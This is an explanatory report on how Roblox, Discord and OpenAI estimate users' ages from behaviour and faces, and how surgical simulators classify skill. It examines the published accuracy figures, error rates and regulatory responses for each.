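Roblox reports a mean average precision above 0.9 on accounts that it held back from training and weighted to resemble its user base. To calculate average precision for one age band, engineers rank all accounts by the model's probability for that band. For each account that is truly in the band, they find what share of the accounts ranked at or above it are in the band. Average precision is the average of these shares, and it is 1 if every account in the band ranks above all the others. Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all bands.

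This score measures how well the system ranks accounts, but not how many children a gate would admit at a given threshold. Averaging the score across bands can also hide a weak one. For example, four bands with scores of 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.71 have a mean just above 0.9.

More than 99% of the system's high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad band from one day to the next. This measures consistency, so a system that mistook the same child for an adult every day would score 100%. Even if only 1% of accounts changed band each day, independently of one another and of the day before, about 26% would change at least once in a month. In practice, the changes probably concentrate in a smaller group of borderline accounts, whose owners would repeatedly gain and lose access to features.

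The third figure is the closest to an error rate. Roblox compared the system's high-confidence estimates with the judgement of trained human reviewers, and for adults the two agreed more than 80% of the time. When they disagree, either could be wrong, and the accounts that reach reviewers through a safety process are unlikely to be typical. Roblox gives no matching figure for children. It tests the system near the boundaries between age bands but has not published the results.

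Two of these figures cover only high-confidence estimates, which makes the task easier. Estimates are least certain for people near an age limit, so leaving out uncertain accounts removes many of the 16- to 19-year-olds. To judge such a figure, a reader also needs to know what share of accounts received high-confidence estimates and how the system treated the rest.

### What happens when the system is unsure

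Discord assigns an account to its adult group or its teen group (ages 13 to 17) only when its model is highly confident. Accounts with too few signals are "unconfirmed", and every new account starts this way. Unconfirmed users can message friends and join voice calls, but cannot enter age-restricted servers, see images that Discord has blurred as sensitive, or speak in Stage channels, which broadcast voice to a large audience.

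Unconfirmed users thus have nearly the same restrictions as teenagers, with one exception. According to Discord's help page on teen protections, a teenager's profile and activity are visible by default to friends and to members of shared servers with 200 people or fewer. An unconfirmed user's profile and activity are visible to members of every server they join, whatever its size. A 13-year-old who opens an account today therefore starts out more exposed to strangers than one whom the model has already identified as a teenager.

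When OpenAI is not confident about a ChatGPT user's age, or has incomplete information, it applies the same protections as for under-18s. These limit graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. An adult can remove these protections by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

Both designs require adults to prove their age when the service knows little about them. They also skew what the company learns about its mistakes, because adults misclassified as teenagers notice the restrictions and can correct the error, while teenagers misclassified as adults have no reason to complain. A company that counts corrections will see many false refusals and hardly any false admissions, and if it retrains the model on those corrections, the model will admit more people.

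### Discord's two launches

Discord announced in February 2026 that it would extend age assurance to users worldwide. According to the digital rights group EFF, Discord planned to put users into a "teen-appropriate experience" from early March if it estimated that they were under 18 or did not know enough about them. Engadget's *Discord will soon require age verification to access adult content* reports that the original announcement mentioned an inference model only as a future addition. After a backlash, Discord presented the model as the normal route for most adults.

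Many users had concluded that everyone would have to scan their face or upload an identity document. They also had recent reasons for distrust. A company that handled Discord's customer service had a security incident in September 2025, and Discord had run a trial with Persona in the UK in January 2026. After the trial, Discord decided not to work with Persona, which did not meet its new requirement that facial estimation happen entirely on the user's device.

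On February 24, Discord postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year. In *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologised and promised that the company would offer more ways to prove age and name every company that carried out checks. Discord would also create a separate type of channel for spoilers, because many communities had been using age-restricted channels for spoilers and politics as well as adult content. Before the launch, it would publish a technical post on how the automatic system worked, including the signals it used. Its regular transparency reports would state how many users had to verify their age, which methods they used and how often the automatic system had made verification unnecessary.

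The delay did not apply where the law already required age checks. Vishnevskiy explained that laws in the UK, Australia and Brazil may require approved methods, such as facial estimation or an identity document, and did not yet let Discord rely on its own inference. In the UK, Discord does not use its model to assign age groups, and every user has the restricted settings until they prove they are adults.

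Discord announced the relaunch on September 22, 2026. Automatic sorting was to begin the next day and reach accounts over that week. Users can look up their age group in their settings. Adults in the wrong group have more ways to correct it, including a credit card, an age range shared by Apple's or Google's app store, and a passport stored in Google Wallet. According to GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway*, Vishnevskiy had already described much of the relaunched system in February.

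Discord's help pages explain how users can appeal if it has wrongly banned them as too young for the service, including after they tried to confirm their age. An adult who uses the video selfie to correct a mistaken age estimate could therefore lose the whole account instead of just some features.

Discord's main claim for the new system is that more than 90% of users will not have to confirm their age. This figure measures inconvenience and is weak evidence of accuracy, since a system that declared everyone an adult would ask nobody. The 90% also includes people who would never have been asked anyway, because Discord says that most users never open age-restricted content or change the default safety settings. It includes teenagers whom the model mistakes for adults, as well as adults whom it mistakes for teenagers but who never try to enter a restricted server.

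Discord says only that its signals are accurate at a level "matching what's possible with biometrics", without specifying the biometric method, ages or threshold. The comparison is not very reassuring near the age limit, where the face model for national ID systems was wrong by about two years on average. Discord concedes in its help pages that "a small percent of accounts will land in the wrong group", but no error rate seems to be public. It also promised to publish a technical post before the launch, which does not seem to have appeared. The data promised for its transparency reports would show how many people Discord asked for proof, but not how many it misjudged.

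A system with a low overall error rate could still wrongly admit a large share of teenagers as adults. Suppose 20% of users are teenagers and the system places 95% of all users correctly. If every mistake were a teenager placed in the adult group, the system would be admitting a quarter of all teenagers.

### ChatGPT and the 12% figure

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT on January 20, 2026. OpenAI did not publish the system's false admission rate, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that it had mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both repeat the figure. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults if that rate held for all of them.

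The rate mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" in which ChatGPT could produce erotic content. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan when briefed in January, and the company later postponed the feature indefinitely. Whether a system is acceptable also depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. A 16-year-old whom the system misses now gets the ordinary chatbot, but with an adult mode the same mistake would have given that teenager access to sexual content.

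The average miss rate of 12% probably hides large differences by age. If 40% of the minors were 16 or 17 and the system missed a quarter of them, it would have to miss only about 3% of the younger ones to reach 12% overall. The report should also give the share of adults misclassified as minors, since OpenAI could lower the miss rate at any time by raising the threshold for accepting someone as an adult, which would misclassify more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was tagging adults as teenagers, and that some of them saw the selfie check as an invasion of privacy.

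The 12% is best read as a result from early 2026, because OpenAI said in January that it would keep refining the model as it learned which signals improved accuracy, and no newer rate seems to be public. More now depends on the predictions. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language or suggestions that the chatbot has feelings. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI enrols every user it detects as under 18.

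According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an account can move from the adult version to the teen version when its age prediction changes. The user then receives an email and a request to verify their age, and verifying as an adult removes the restrictions. If a parent lets a child use the account for homework, the system may be working as intended when it makes this change, but the parent still has to verify their age to remove the restrictions.

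### The case for inference and the case against

The strongest argument for inferring age from behaviour is that the tricks that work on one-off checks rarely work on it. A child can ask an older cousin to show their face or a document, but the cousin cannot supply years of adult behaviour on the child's account. Lueks and colleagues cite this advantage and add that continuous checking can detect when a younger person takes over an older person's account.

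How well this works for shared accounts depends on how they are shared. If an adult gives his account to a younger brother, all the new activity is the child's, and the system should detect the change once enough of it has built up. Until then, the child has an adult's access. If the adult lends the account for an hour each weekend, nearly all of the recorded activity is still his, and the system may never detect the child.

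The main weakness of inference is that it needs an account history, which new accounts lack. Lueks and colleagues warn that users may respond by opening a series of accounts and dropping each one before the system has learned enough. A service can prevent this by restricting all new accounts, as Discord does, but every new adult who wants the full service must then prove their age by other means. Inference therefore spares long-standing users a document check much more often than it spares new ones.

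Lueks and colleagues expect the method to work better with more data, which gives companies a reason to collect and keep more, and to push visitors to open accounts where they might have browsed without one. They think only large platforms with user accounts are likely to hold enough data. Australia's age assurance technology trial, whose 2025 report they cite, also considered combining platform data with outside sources such as electoral enrolment, school year and the history of an email address. Being on an electoral roll is much stronger evidence of adulthood than a taste in games, but a service has to know who the user is to check it. The public is also uneasy about this kind of profiling, even when it protects children.

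Neighbouring ages remain the hardest to tell apart. Citing the trial's report, Lueks and colleagues doubt that behaviour can distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, a distinction that Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media depends on. Two such teenagers may be in the same class, play the same games and talk to the same friends, so the signals that Roblox and Discord collect would be nearly identical. Account age does not help much, because the two may well have joined in the same month.

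Consistent with their low confidence in inference, Lueks and colleagues relay other experts' suggestion that it could signal when someone needs a more precise check. Roblox uses its behavioural system in roughly this way, to question an age that a face check has already established. Discord relies more on inference, because the model's result alone can give access to adult spaces to a user who has never proved their age.

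## What happened when Roblox tied chat to estimated age?

Roblox's behavioural system checks an age that Roblox has already assigned, usually by estimating it from the user's face. Since January 2026, anyone who wants to chat on Roblox has had to show their face to a camera or submit an identity document, and the resulting age group determines whom they may talk to. Roblox has about 144 million daily users and accepts children from the age of five, which makes this the largest test so far of using estimated age to control chat in a game.

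### How software estimates age from a face

Face recognition compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is. Age estimation needs no stored faces, because it only asks how old the face looks. As Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, point out, an estimator can therefore work without keeping the photo or any data derived from it. A typical check has four steps:

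1. The user looks into the camera of a phone or computer, and software checks for signs of fraud, such as a photo in place of a live person.
2. The software finds the face, then rotates and crops the image so that the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place.
3. A neural network turns the image into an age in years. Its makers trained it on photos of people of known age, adjusting it until its guesses came close.
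4. The service converts the age into an age group. According to Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation*, the company deletes the images and video immediately after processing.

The US standards institute NIST runs the best-known independent tests. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photos. For the 2024 report, Hanaoka and colleagues tested six algorithms on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. For children, they used visa photos from consular offices in Mexico, roughly 90,000 to 100,000 at each age from 5 to 17. The table gives the range across the six algorithms.

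| True age | Lowest mean absolute error (years) | Highest mean absolute error (years) | Largest share placed within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.64 | 50.2% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 49.0% |
| 10 | 1.68 | 3.68 | 41.5% |
| 13 | 2.17 | 5.17 | 34.5% |
| 15 | 2.61 | 5.29 | 29.4% |
| 17 | 2.69 | 4.69 | 30.3% |

Even the best algorithms estimate age less accurately for older children than for younger ones. One probable reason is that puberty starts at different ages, so two 14-year-olds can look several years apart.

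The errors also tend to go in one direction. In the August 2025 update, Hanaoka and colleagues report average errors by sex and region of birth. Two algorithms from the Czech Technical University in Prague and two from the company Cyberlink overestimated the age of 14-year-olds in every group, by 0.9 to 6.6 years on average. The pattern reverses with age. One of the Czech algorithms overestimated the age of East Asian women by 3.4 years at 14, was right on average at 21, and underestimated it by 4.5 years at 30. A likely explanation is that a network keeps its average error low by shifting its estimates towards the middle of the ages it was trained on, which makes them too high for teenagers and too low for older adults. Overestimating teenagers is the more dangerous mistake for a system meant to keep children apart from adults.

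Newer algorithms have improved, though less for teenagers than for other tasks. In October 2024, Yoti's algorithm had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. It still placed only 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that group, and wrongly placed 8.3% of children aged 8 to 12 there, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. By August 2025, the lowest error for ages 13 to 16 was about 2.0 years and the tenth-best company's was 3.86, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*.

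Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in NIST's May 15, 2026 results have lower errors and smaller differences between demographic groups. In NIST's Challenge 25 test, the software passes only people who look at least 25, and a false positive is a minor who passes. The company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, 1.7%. An online alcohol shop can use the same seven-year margin above 18 and send everyone who looks under 25 to a document check. Roblox's age groups have no margin between them, so the low Challenge 25 rates are weak evidence of how well an algorithm would sort Roblox's users.

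### Six age groups and who may talk to whom

Roblox places each checked user in one of six groups: under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, or 21 and over. In its reply to the UK regulator Ofcom, Roblox set out the rules for chat inside games:

| Age group | Chat in games | May chat with | Voice chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Off unless a parent turns it on | Under 13 | No |
| 9–12 | On | Under 16 | No |
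| 13–15 | On | 9 to 17 | Yes |
| 16–17 | On | 13 to 24 | Yes |
| 18–20, and 21 and over | On | 16 and over | Yes |

Users in every group can also chat with trusted friends, people they know and have added to a separate list. One-to-one messages inside games are off by default for 9- to 12-year-olds.

Two of the rules conflict. A 17-year-old can chat with people up to 24, but a 30-year-old can chat with anyone 16 or older. Roblox might require both users' rules to allow a conversation, which would prevent these two from chatting. But none of the six groups ends at 24, so the software would need something more precise than a user's age group to apply that limit.

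### From voluntary check to condition of use

In September 2025, Roblox made nine commitments to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. According to eSafety's *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*, they included switching off chat for Australian children until they had gone through age estimation, and preventing under-16s from chatting with adults afterwards. Australia was about to ban under-16s from social media, but eSafety had confirmed that the ban would not cover Roblox.

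Roblox opened the face check to volunteers in November 2025. It planned to require the check for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December, according to SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban* (2025). In January 2026 it extended the requirement worldwide, so users cannot avoid the check by pretending to be in another country.

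In April 2026, Roblox announced that it would use age to limit which games users can open, in addition to chat. The new account types are Roblox Kids for ages 5 to 8 and Roblox Select for ages 9 to 15. Users who have not completed an age check get only children's content and cannot communicate, according to Mediaweek's *Roblox expands age checks amid child safety pressure* (2026). The accounts reached Australia in May and the rest of the world in June.

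Roblox has described the age checks as "entirely optional" and necessary only for chat. Since Roblox introduced the new accounts, however, an adult who declines to be checked loses access to games meant for adults as well as chat.

### What the first months showed

About a month after the worldwide launch, 45% of daily users, or about 65 million people, had completed an age check by face or document, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). The other 79 million or so could not chat.

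The effect on conversation was probably larger than those numbers suggest, because a chat needs at least two people who have completed the check. If 45% of users have completed it and two users meet at random, the chance that both can chat is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, before excluding pairs whose age groups can't chat with each other. The real figure was presumably higher, since the people who most wanted to chat had the most reason to take the check, and friends may have taken it together. Even so, many players who had completed the check would have found nobody in the game to talk to.

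The checks also confirmed that many children had typed a false birthday. In its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Roblox reported that age-checked users were younger than self-reported ages had indicated. The comparison is imperfect, because users who take a check may differ from those who do not. But if the estimator overestimates teenagers' ages, as many do, Roblox's users are even younger than the checks indicate. The gap between checked and self-reported ages is the best evidence for the policy, because it shows that typed birthdays were a poor basis for deciding who could talk to children.

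WIRED reported as early as January that the software was classing children as adults and adults as children. Its evidence came from users' complaints, which cannot show how common the errors were. Roblox conceded to Ofcom that "mistakes can happen" but did not say how often. Even a 1% error rate in the checks completed by February would have put about 650,000 users in the wrong age group.

WIRED also reported that some parents completed the check for their children. A parent may see this as giving permission, but the software estimates the parent's age, perhaps quite accurately, and puts the child's account in an adult group.

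WIRED found people selling accounts that had already passed an age check. The buyer gets the seller's age group without facing the camera. A child who buys an adult's account escapes restrictions meant to protect children, but an adult who buys a child's account gains access to children. Roblox acknowledged to Ofcom that people can get around its rules by using someone else's account or sharing a device. It relies on its behavioural system to address this, but the system needs time to detect a new owner, who can do harm in the meantime.

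### Why a small error can separate friends

Roblox says that the estimator it uses, made by the company Persona, has a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18. This allows a rough calculation of how often it picks the wrong group. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The standard deviation is then

σ = 1.4 × √(π/2) ≈ 1.75 years

For an age group that spans w years, with users spread evenly across it, the share whom the software places in the correct group is

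share = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1 − (2σ/w) × (φ(0) − φ(w/σ))

where Φ is the proportion of the normal distribution below a point, as before, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. The group for ages 13 to 15 spans three years, from the 13th birthday to the day before the 16th. The formula gives about 55% in the correct group, 22% in a younger group and 22% in an older one. About 4% would be classed as adults.

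With Yoti's error of 1.88 years, the same method predicts that the software would recognise 55% of 13- to 16-year-olds as being in that age group, close to the 57% that NIST measured. The estimate for Roblox is probably optimistic, because errors in estimated age are usually larger for teenagers than for younger children and tend to be overestimates.

Most of these mistakes put a user in the neighbouring group, and neighbouring groups can still chat. But users under 16 cannot chat with anyone two groups away unless they are trusted friends, so a mistake stops friends from chatting when it puts them that far apart. Friends aged 12 and 15 can chat if the software places both correctly. If it judges the 15-year-old to be 16, they no longer can, even if the estimate is wrong by only two months. Classmates aged 13 and 15 also lose the ability to chat with each other if the software judges them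 to be 12 and 16.

Users whose age is near the edge of a group are the most likely to be misplaced. On the same assumptions, the software would place a user aged fifteen and a half in an older group 39% of the time, and in an adult group 8% of the time. A misplaced user may find that they can no longer chat with a friend and not realise that an age estimate is the cause. Trusted friends can still chat across groups, but only if they know about the trusted friends list and qualify to use it.

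### Why an overestimated child is worse off than an unchecked one

A 14-year-old who never takes the age check cannot chat, so strangers cannot approach them that way. If the software estimates the same child's age as 18, the child can chat with users aged 16 and over, who are mostly adults and include strangers. The child can no longer chat with 14- and 15-year-old classmates unless they are trusted friends.

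Placing a child in an adult group also misleads the people around the child. Other users have reason to think everyone in the adult groups is an adult, so someone who begins a sexual conversation with the child can say they believed this. A parent who knows that Roblox checks ages may supervise less. Before January 2026, the child could at least have talked to friends as well as strangers.

If 4% of 13- to 15-year-olds are in this position, that is nearly 40,000 of every million who take the check. For most of the others, the age groups keep adult strangers out of chat, as Roblox intended. Whether the policy makes children safer overall depends on how many are in each group and what happens to them there. Roblox has published data on neither, and it told Ofcom that it was still assessing the overall effect of the checks.

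The opposite error is also dangerous because it lets an adult chat with children. Most adults judged too young will be annoyed and want to correct the mistake, but one who intends to harm children has good reason not to report it.

### Roblox's defence

Roblox relies first on Persona's test results. The Age Check Certification Scheme, an independent UK testing body, measured an average error of 1.4 years for people under 18. But that average includes young children, whose ages are easier to estimate. In NIST's 2024 tests, Incode's algorithm had an average error of about 1.7 years when each age from 0 to 17 was weighted equally, but its error was 2.3 years at age 13 and about 2.7 years from 15 to 17. Persona's error may rise similarly at the ages where Roblox has drawn three of its boundaries.

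NIST's results cannot settle the matter, because its August 2025 list has no algorithm under Persona's name. Some in the industry argue that estimators do better on real-world photos than on NIST's. This is plausible, since Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms did worse on border photos, which officers take quickly with cheap webcams, than on photos from immigration offices, and a modern phone may well take a better picture than either. However, NIST's tests left out cosmetics, disguises and live sessions that allow repeated attempts. A child at home who wants to look older can use all of these, so estimators could equally do worse in real use.

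The second part of the defence is that Roblox combines face estimation with identity documents, parental controls and the behavioural system. It also blocks images and videos in chat, does not encrypt messages, and uses software and human moderators to look for signs of grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust in order to abuse them. These chat protections do not depend on a correct age, so they still offer some help to a child whose age the software has misjudged. However, Roblox has not published how often the combined system gets children's ages wrong.

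Roblox also says that users aged 18 or over can correct a wrong estimate by redoing the face check once or verifying their age with a document, and that a parent can correct a child's age once through parental controls. Limiting retries makes sense, because otherwise users could keep trying until they got a favourable estimate. But a second face check is a weak remedy for an adult who looks young, since the software will probably make the same mistake. A document is more reliable, for those who have one and are willing to upload it. A teenager judged too young has to rely on a parent, and one judged too old may not want to correct the error.

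### What regulators and courts have done

By late 2025, Roblox faced more than 35 lawsuits in the US, many over children's safety. Because legal pressure came before the checks, the number of suits doesn't measure how well the checks work. Several states have also sued. *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reports that Nevada settled for $12 million in May 2026. The settlement requires both a document and a face estimate where Roblox now accepts either, which suggests that the state did not consider the face check sufficient by itself.

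In the *Letter to Roblox* of August 12, 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) asked why the new age settings do not apply to chat functions that developers build into their own games. Outside developers make most of the games on Roblox, and two users whom Roblox would keep apart may be able to talk through a game's own chat, even if the software has estimated both ages perfectly. The senators also asked how many accounts users had reported for alleged sexual exploitation or abuse of minors in each year from 2023 to 2025, what share of the allegations a human investigated, and how many of the accounts Roblox banned. Figures for 2026 would also be needed to show whether reports fell after the checks began.

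The Australian regulator found other ways around the gate. eSafety tested Roblox in 2026 and published its findings that August:

- Adults could send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's consent.
- Adults and children could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games.
- Anyone on the platform could see a child's connections.
- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including interests, and the child had no option to hide it.

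These findings show that Roblox had restricted chat but left other forms of contact open. An adult who could not message a child in a game could still find the child's profile and send a request. The findings are not about the accuracy of the age estimates.

Roblox disputes that it broke any rules and believes it meets its obligations under Australian law. It told The Nightly that it had delivered on its commitments to eSafety (*Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety*, 2026). It still signed a court-enforceable undertaking, which lasts three years according to Sinha's *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia* (2026). Roblox promised to require a parent's consent before adults can contact children they do not know, to make children's accounts private by default and to tell users the outcome of their complaints. It had three months to make the changes,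 until about November 2026, and eSafety can go to the Federal Court if Roblox breaches the undertaking.

The undertaking also requires Roblox to hire an independent auditor, the first such audit to result from Australia's Online Safety Act. The auditor must assess how effective Roblox's safety measures are, including how it has deployed age estimation. To settle the dispute over accuracy, the audit would have to compare estimates with documented ages for users on either side of 13, 16 and 18, and count the children Roblox has placed with adults.

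## Can a surgical simulator tell a surgeon from a student?

Surgical skill has no record like a birth certificate to check estimates against, so researchers train classifiers to predict a stand-in, usually a person's job title or number of past operations.

Classifiers separate practising surgeons from medical students quite reliably, but they do much worse with the trainees in between. One robotic surgery classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance when researchers tested it on surgeons who weren't in its training data.

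### What a simulator records

In a typical surgical simulator, the user holds instruments attached to sensors and small motors. The sensors track the instruments, and the motors push back when a virtual instrument touches virtual tissue, so the computer logs both movement and force. NeuroVR, the brain-surgery simulator that Mirchi and colleagues used at McGill University in Montreal, records this data 50 times a second. Some simulators also use a headset. *Evaluation of a Virtual Reality Percutaneous Nephrolithotomy (PCNL) Surgical Simulator* (Sainsbury, Łącki and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator for practising kidney stone removal that shows the user a virtual operating theatre. It saves the position and orientation of the tools, which software later uses to rate the user.

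Software turns the log into measures such as how far and how fast the instruments moved, how hard they pressed, how much tumour and healthy tissue the user removed, and how quickly the virtual patient bled. The knee simulator in *Construct Validity of a Virtual Reality Simulator for Surgical Training* also records how often the camera bumps into tissue and how far the tools move out of the camera's view.

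Some exercises separate experienced users from beginners much better than others. When examining a joint with a probe on the knee simulator, surgeons took a median of 170.5 seconds and second-year residents took 346. The surgeons moved the camera 47 centimetres, compared with 123 centimetres for the residents. But in an exercise on holding the camera steady, both groups had a median accuracy of 100%.

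### How the Virtual Operative Assistant reaches a verdict

Mirchi and colleagues built their classifier in these steps:

1. They used 270 measures calculated from the recordings of 50 people.
2. A search program added and removed measures, looking for the combination that classified people best. It ended with four.
3. They converted each measure to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the training group.
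4. They trained a linear support vector machine. This method looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups, and it produces a weight for each measure plus a constant.
5. For a new trainee, the program multiplies each z-score by its weight and adds up the results and the constant. A total above zero means "skilled", and a total below zero means "novice".

The weights are −1.49 for the distance between the instrument tips, −0.60 for force, −0.51 for bleeding and −0.27 for acceleration. Because all four are negative, a below-average value always counts towards "skilled". If a trainee keeps the tips one standard deviation closer together than average but causes bleeding 1.5 standard deviations faster than average, the first measure adds 1.49 to the score and the second subtracts 0.77. If the other two measures are average, the total is 0.72 before the constant is added,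 so the program may well classify this trainee as skilled despite the bleeding.

The search selected measures that separate the groups, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most to a patient. Tip distance has by far the largest weight, but the experienced neurosurgeons the team consulted thought force and bleeding were more important, so the program teaches those first.

The targets trainees must reach are also less demanding than they may sound. The program separates "novice" from "skilled" values at the average of all the training data, which came from 28 skilled participants and 22 novices. If the team had recruited more students, and they had caused more bleeding, the bleeding target would have been easier to reach.

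Mirchi and colleagues trained the classifier on 49 people, tested it on the fiftieth, and repeated this until they had left out each person once. However, they do not describe repeating the search for measures in each round. If they searched only once, using all 50 people, then data from the person left out had already influenced the choice of the four measures. Among 270 candidates, about 13 would differ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level by chance alone, so a search can easily pick measures that suit these particular 50 people.

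Even without this problem, a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval is about 81% to 97% for the classifier's 92% accuracy and about 7% to 39% for its 18% false admission rate. It misclassified none of the skilled participants, but its false refusal rate could still be as high as 10%.

### Four ranks and a continuous score

The classifier grew out of an earlier McGill study. Winkler-Schwartz, Yilmaz and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Identification of Surgical and Operative Factors Associated With Surgical Expertise*, tried to sort 50 people into four ranks instead of two: neurosurgeons; fellows and senior residents; junior residents; and medical students. Each person removed a virtual tumour five times.

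The researchers compared four algorithms. K-nearest neighbour did best, placing 45 of the 50 people in the correct rank (90%). It gives each person the most common rank among the people with the most similar measurements. The others reached 84%, 78% and 76%. All four did much better than always guessing the largest rank, which would have been right 28% of the time. But 90% is the best of four results from the same small group, and the average of the four is 82%.

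The support vector machine had the lowest accuracy, 76%, which rose to 92% when Mirchi and colleagues adapted the model to two groups. Much of the improvement probably came from the easier task, because confusing a neurosurgeon with a senior resident no longer counted as an error.

*Continuous monitoring of surgical bimanual expertise using deep neural networks* (Yilmaz, Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) describes a later McGill system that scores the surgeon throughout the operation. It uses a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier moments in a sequence. The network takes in 16 measures every 0.2 seconds and produces a score, normally between −1 (novice) and 1 (expert).

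Yilmaz and colleagues trained the network only on the two extremes of experience, 14 neurosurgeons and 12 medical students, who each performed six operations. They labelled every moment of a neurosurgeon's operation 1 and every moment of a student's −1. They acknowledge that this is crude, since a skilled surgeon may have clumsy moments. They put all of a person's recordings into a single set (training, validation or test), which left about four people for the test. They then used the network to score 24 residents and fellows.

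The average score rose with rank, from −0.40 for students to −0.11 for junior residents, 0.26 for senior residents and fellows, and 0.51 for neurosurgeons. The averages for students and neurosurgeons include people the network had trained on, which probably exaggerates the gaps at both ends. The network had not trained on any of the junior or senior trainees, so comparing those two groups is fairest. Their averages differed by 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.64.

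The system is much less informative about an individual. A trainee's score rose by 0.092 on average for each year of training, but judging from the published figures, individual scores typically lay about 0.29 above or below this trend. That gap equals about three years of average improvement, so the score could not place a resident in the right year. Year of training accounted for 31% of the variation among trainees. The rest could be real differences in skill, errors by the network or both, and the study had no independent measure of skill to distinguish them.

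The number of people at each rank is the same in all three McGill studies, so they appear to use the same 50 participants from one university. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the results would hold elsewhere. The McGill group also wrote a checklist for such research, *Best Practices* (2019), which gives a study an overall score and separate scores for its parts, so reviewers can see where it is weak.

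### Why reported accuracy ranges from 58% to 100%

Accuracy depends heavily on which groups the researchers compared. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

| Study | Groups | Reported accuracy | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Construct Validity of a Virtual Reality Simulator for Surgical Training* | 20 second-year residents, 10 surgeons with at least 500 procedures | 100% | 67% |
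| Mirchi and colleagues | 28 skilled, 22 novices | 92% | 56% |
| Winkler-Schwartz and colleagues | Four ranks, 50 people | 76–90% | 28% |
| Ebina and colleagues, three groups | 32 experts, 18 intermediates, 20 novices | 58–69% | 46% |
| Ebina and colleagues, two groups | 32 experts, 38 others | 69–73% | 54% |

The knee simulator's perfect score is the least convincing of these results. The residents had no experience of this kind of surgery, while each surgeon had performed at least 500 procedures. The study describes no separate test group, so the researchers seem to have fitted the statistical model and measured its accuracy on the same 30 people.

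The simulator also supplied 119 measurements for each person. When there are more measurements than people, a model can nearly always find a weighted sum that separates two groups perfectly, even if people were assigned to the groups at random. If the model used all 119, its 100% accuracy was almost guaranteed. The result is stronger evidence if the model used only a few, but it still needs a test on new people.

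*Automatic assessment of laparoscopic surgical skill competence based on motion metrics* (Ebina, Abe and colleagues, 2022) used a more lifelike test. Laparoscopic surgeons operate through small cuts using long instruments and a camera. Seventy people worked on pig organs inside a training box while six infrared cameras tracked their instruments. Experts had done at least 50 laparoscopic operations, intermediates 10 to 49, and novices fewer than 10. The best algorithm sorted people into these three groups with 68.6% accuracy when they cut tissue away from a large blood vessel, and 58.4% when they stitched a kidney. Accuracy rose only to 72.9% and 69.2% when the task was to separate experts from everyone else.

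These results are the most realistic in the table because they include people near the boundary. A surgeon's fiftieth operation moves them into the expert category without changing much about them. If the software calls a surgeon with 49 operations an expert, that counts as an error, even if the surgeon operates as well as one with 51.

The figures may slightly overstate how well the software performs. Nineteen people took part in both rounds of data collection, and the researchers do not mention keeping each person's sessions together when they split the data for training and testing. As in the phone study by Nguyen and colleagues, the software may therefore have recognised some of the people in the test.

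Ebina and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which software predicted competence with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 73% in their own study. The earlier study had 4 experts and 26 novices, so calling everyone a novice would have been 87% accurate.

### What happens to surgeons in the middle

*Decoding surgical competence* (Ghosh, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a pass mark affects people between novice and experienced surgeon. The study analysed videos of 41 people who had each removed three virtual lobes of a lung. The 22 novices were medical students. The 10 intermediates were surgical trainees who had done up to 50 real lobe removals, but only five on average. The 9 experienced surgeons had each done more than 50.

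One researcher watched every video and marked the start and end of eight kinds of action, such as cutting or placing a stapler. Software then turned the timing and number of these actions into a single score. The method is only partly automatic, although Ghosh and colleagues expect the marking to be automated too.

To set a pass mark, they drew one bell curve for the novices' scores and another for the experienced surgeons' scores, and put the mark where the curves cross, at 0.13. The intermediates had no influence on it. Their average score was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The share of a group that passes is

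share = 1 − Φ((0.13 − average) / standard deviation)

where Φ again gives the proportion of the bell curve below a point. The next table is a confusion matrix, which sets each person's actual group against the classifier's verdict. Ghosh and colleagues give the results for the two extremes, and the same formula supplies the intermediates.

| Actual group | Passes as competent | Fails |
|---|---|---|
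| Experienced surgeons | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Intermediates | 49.0% | 51.0% |
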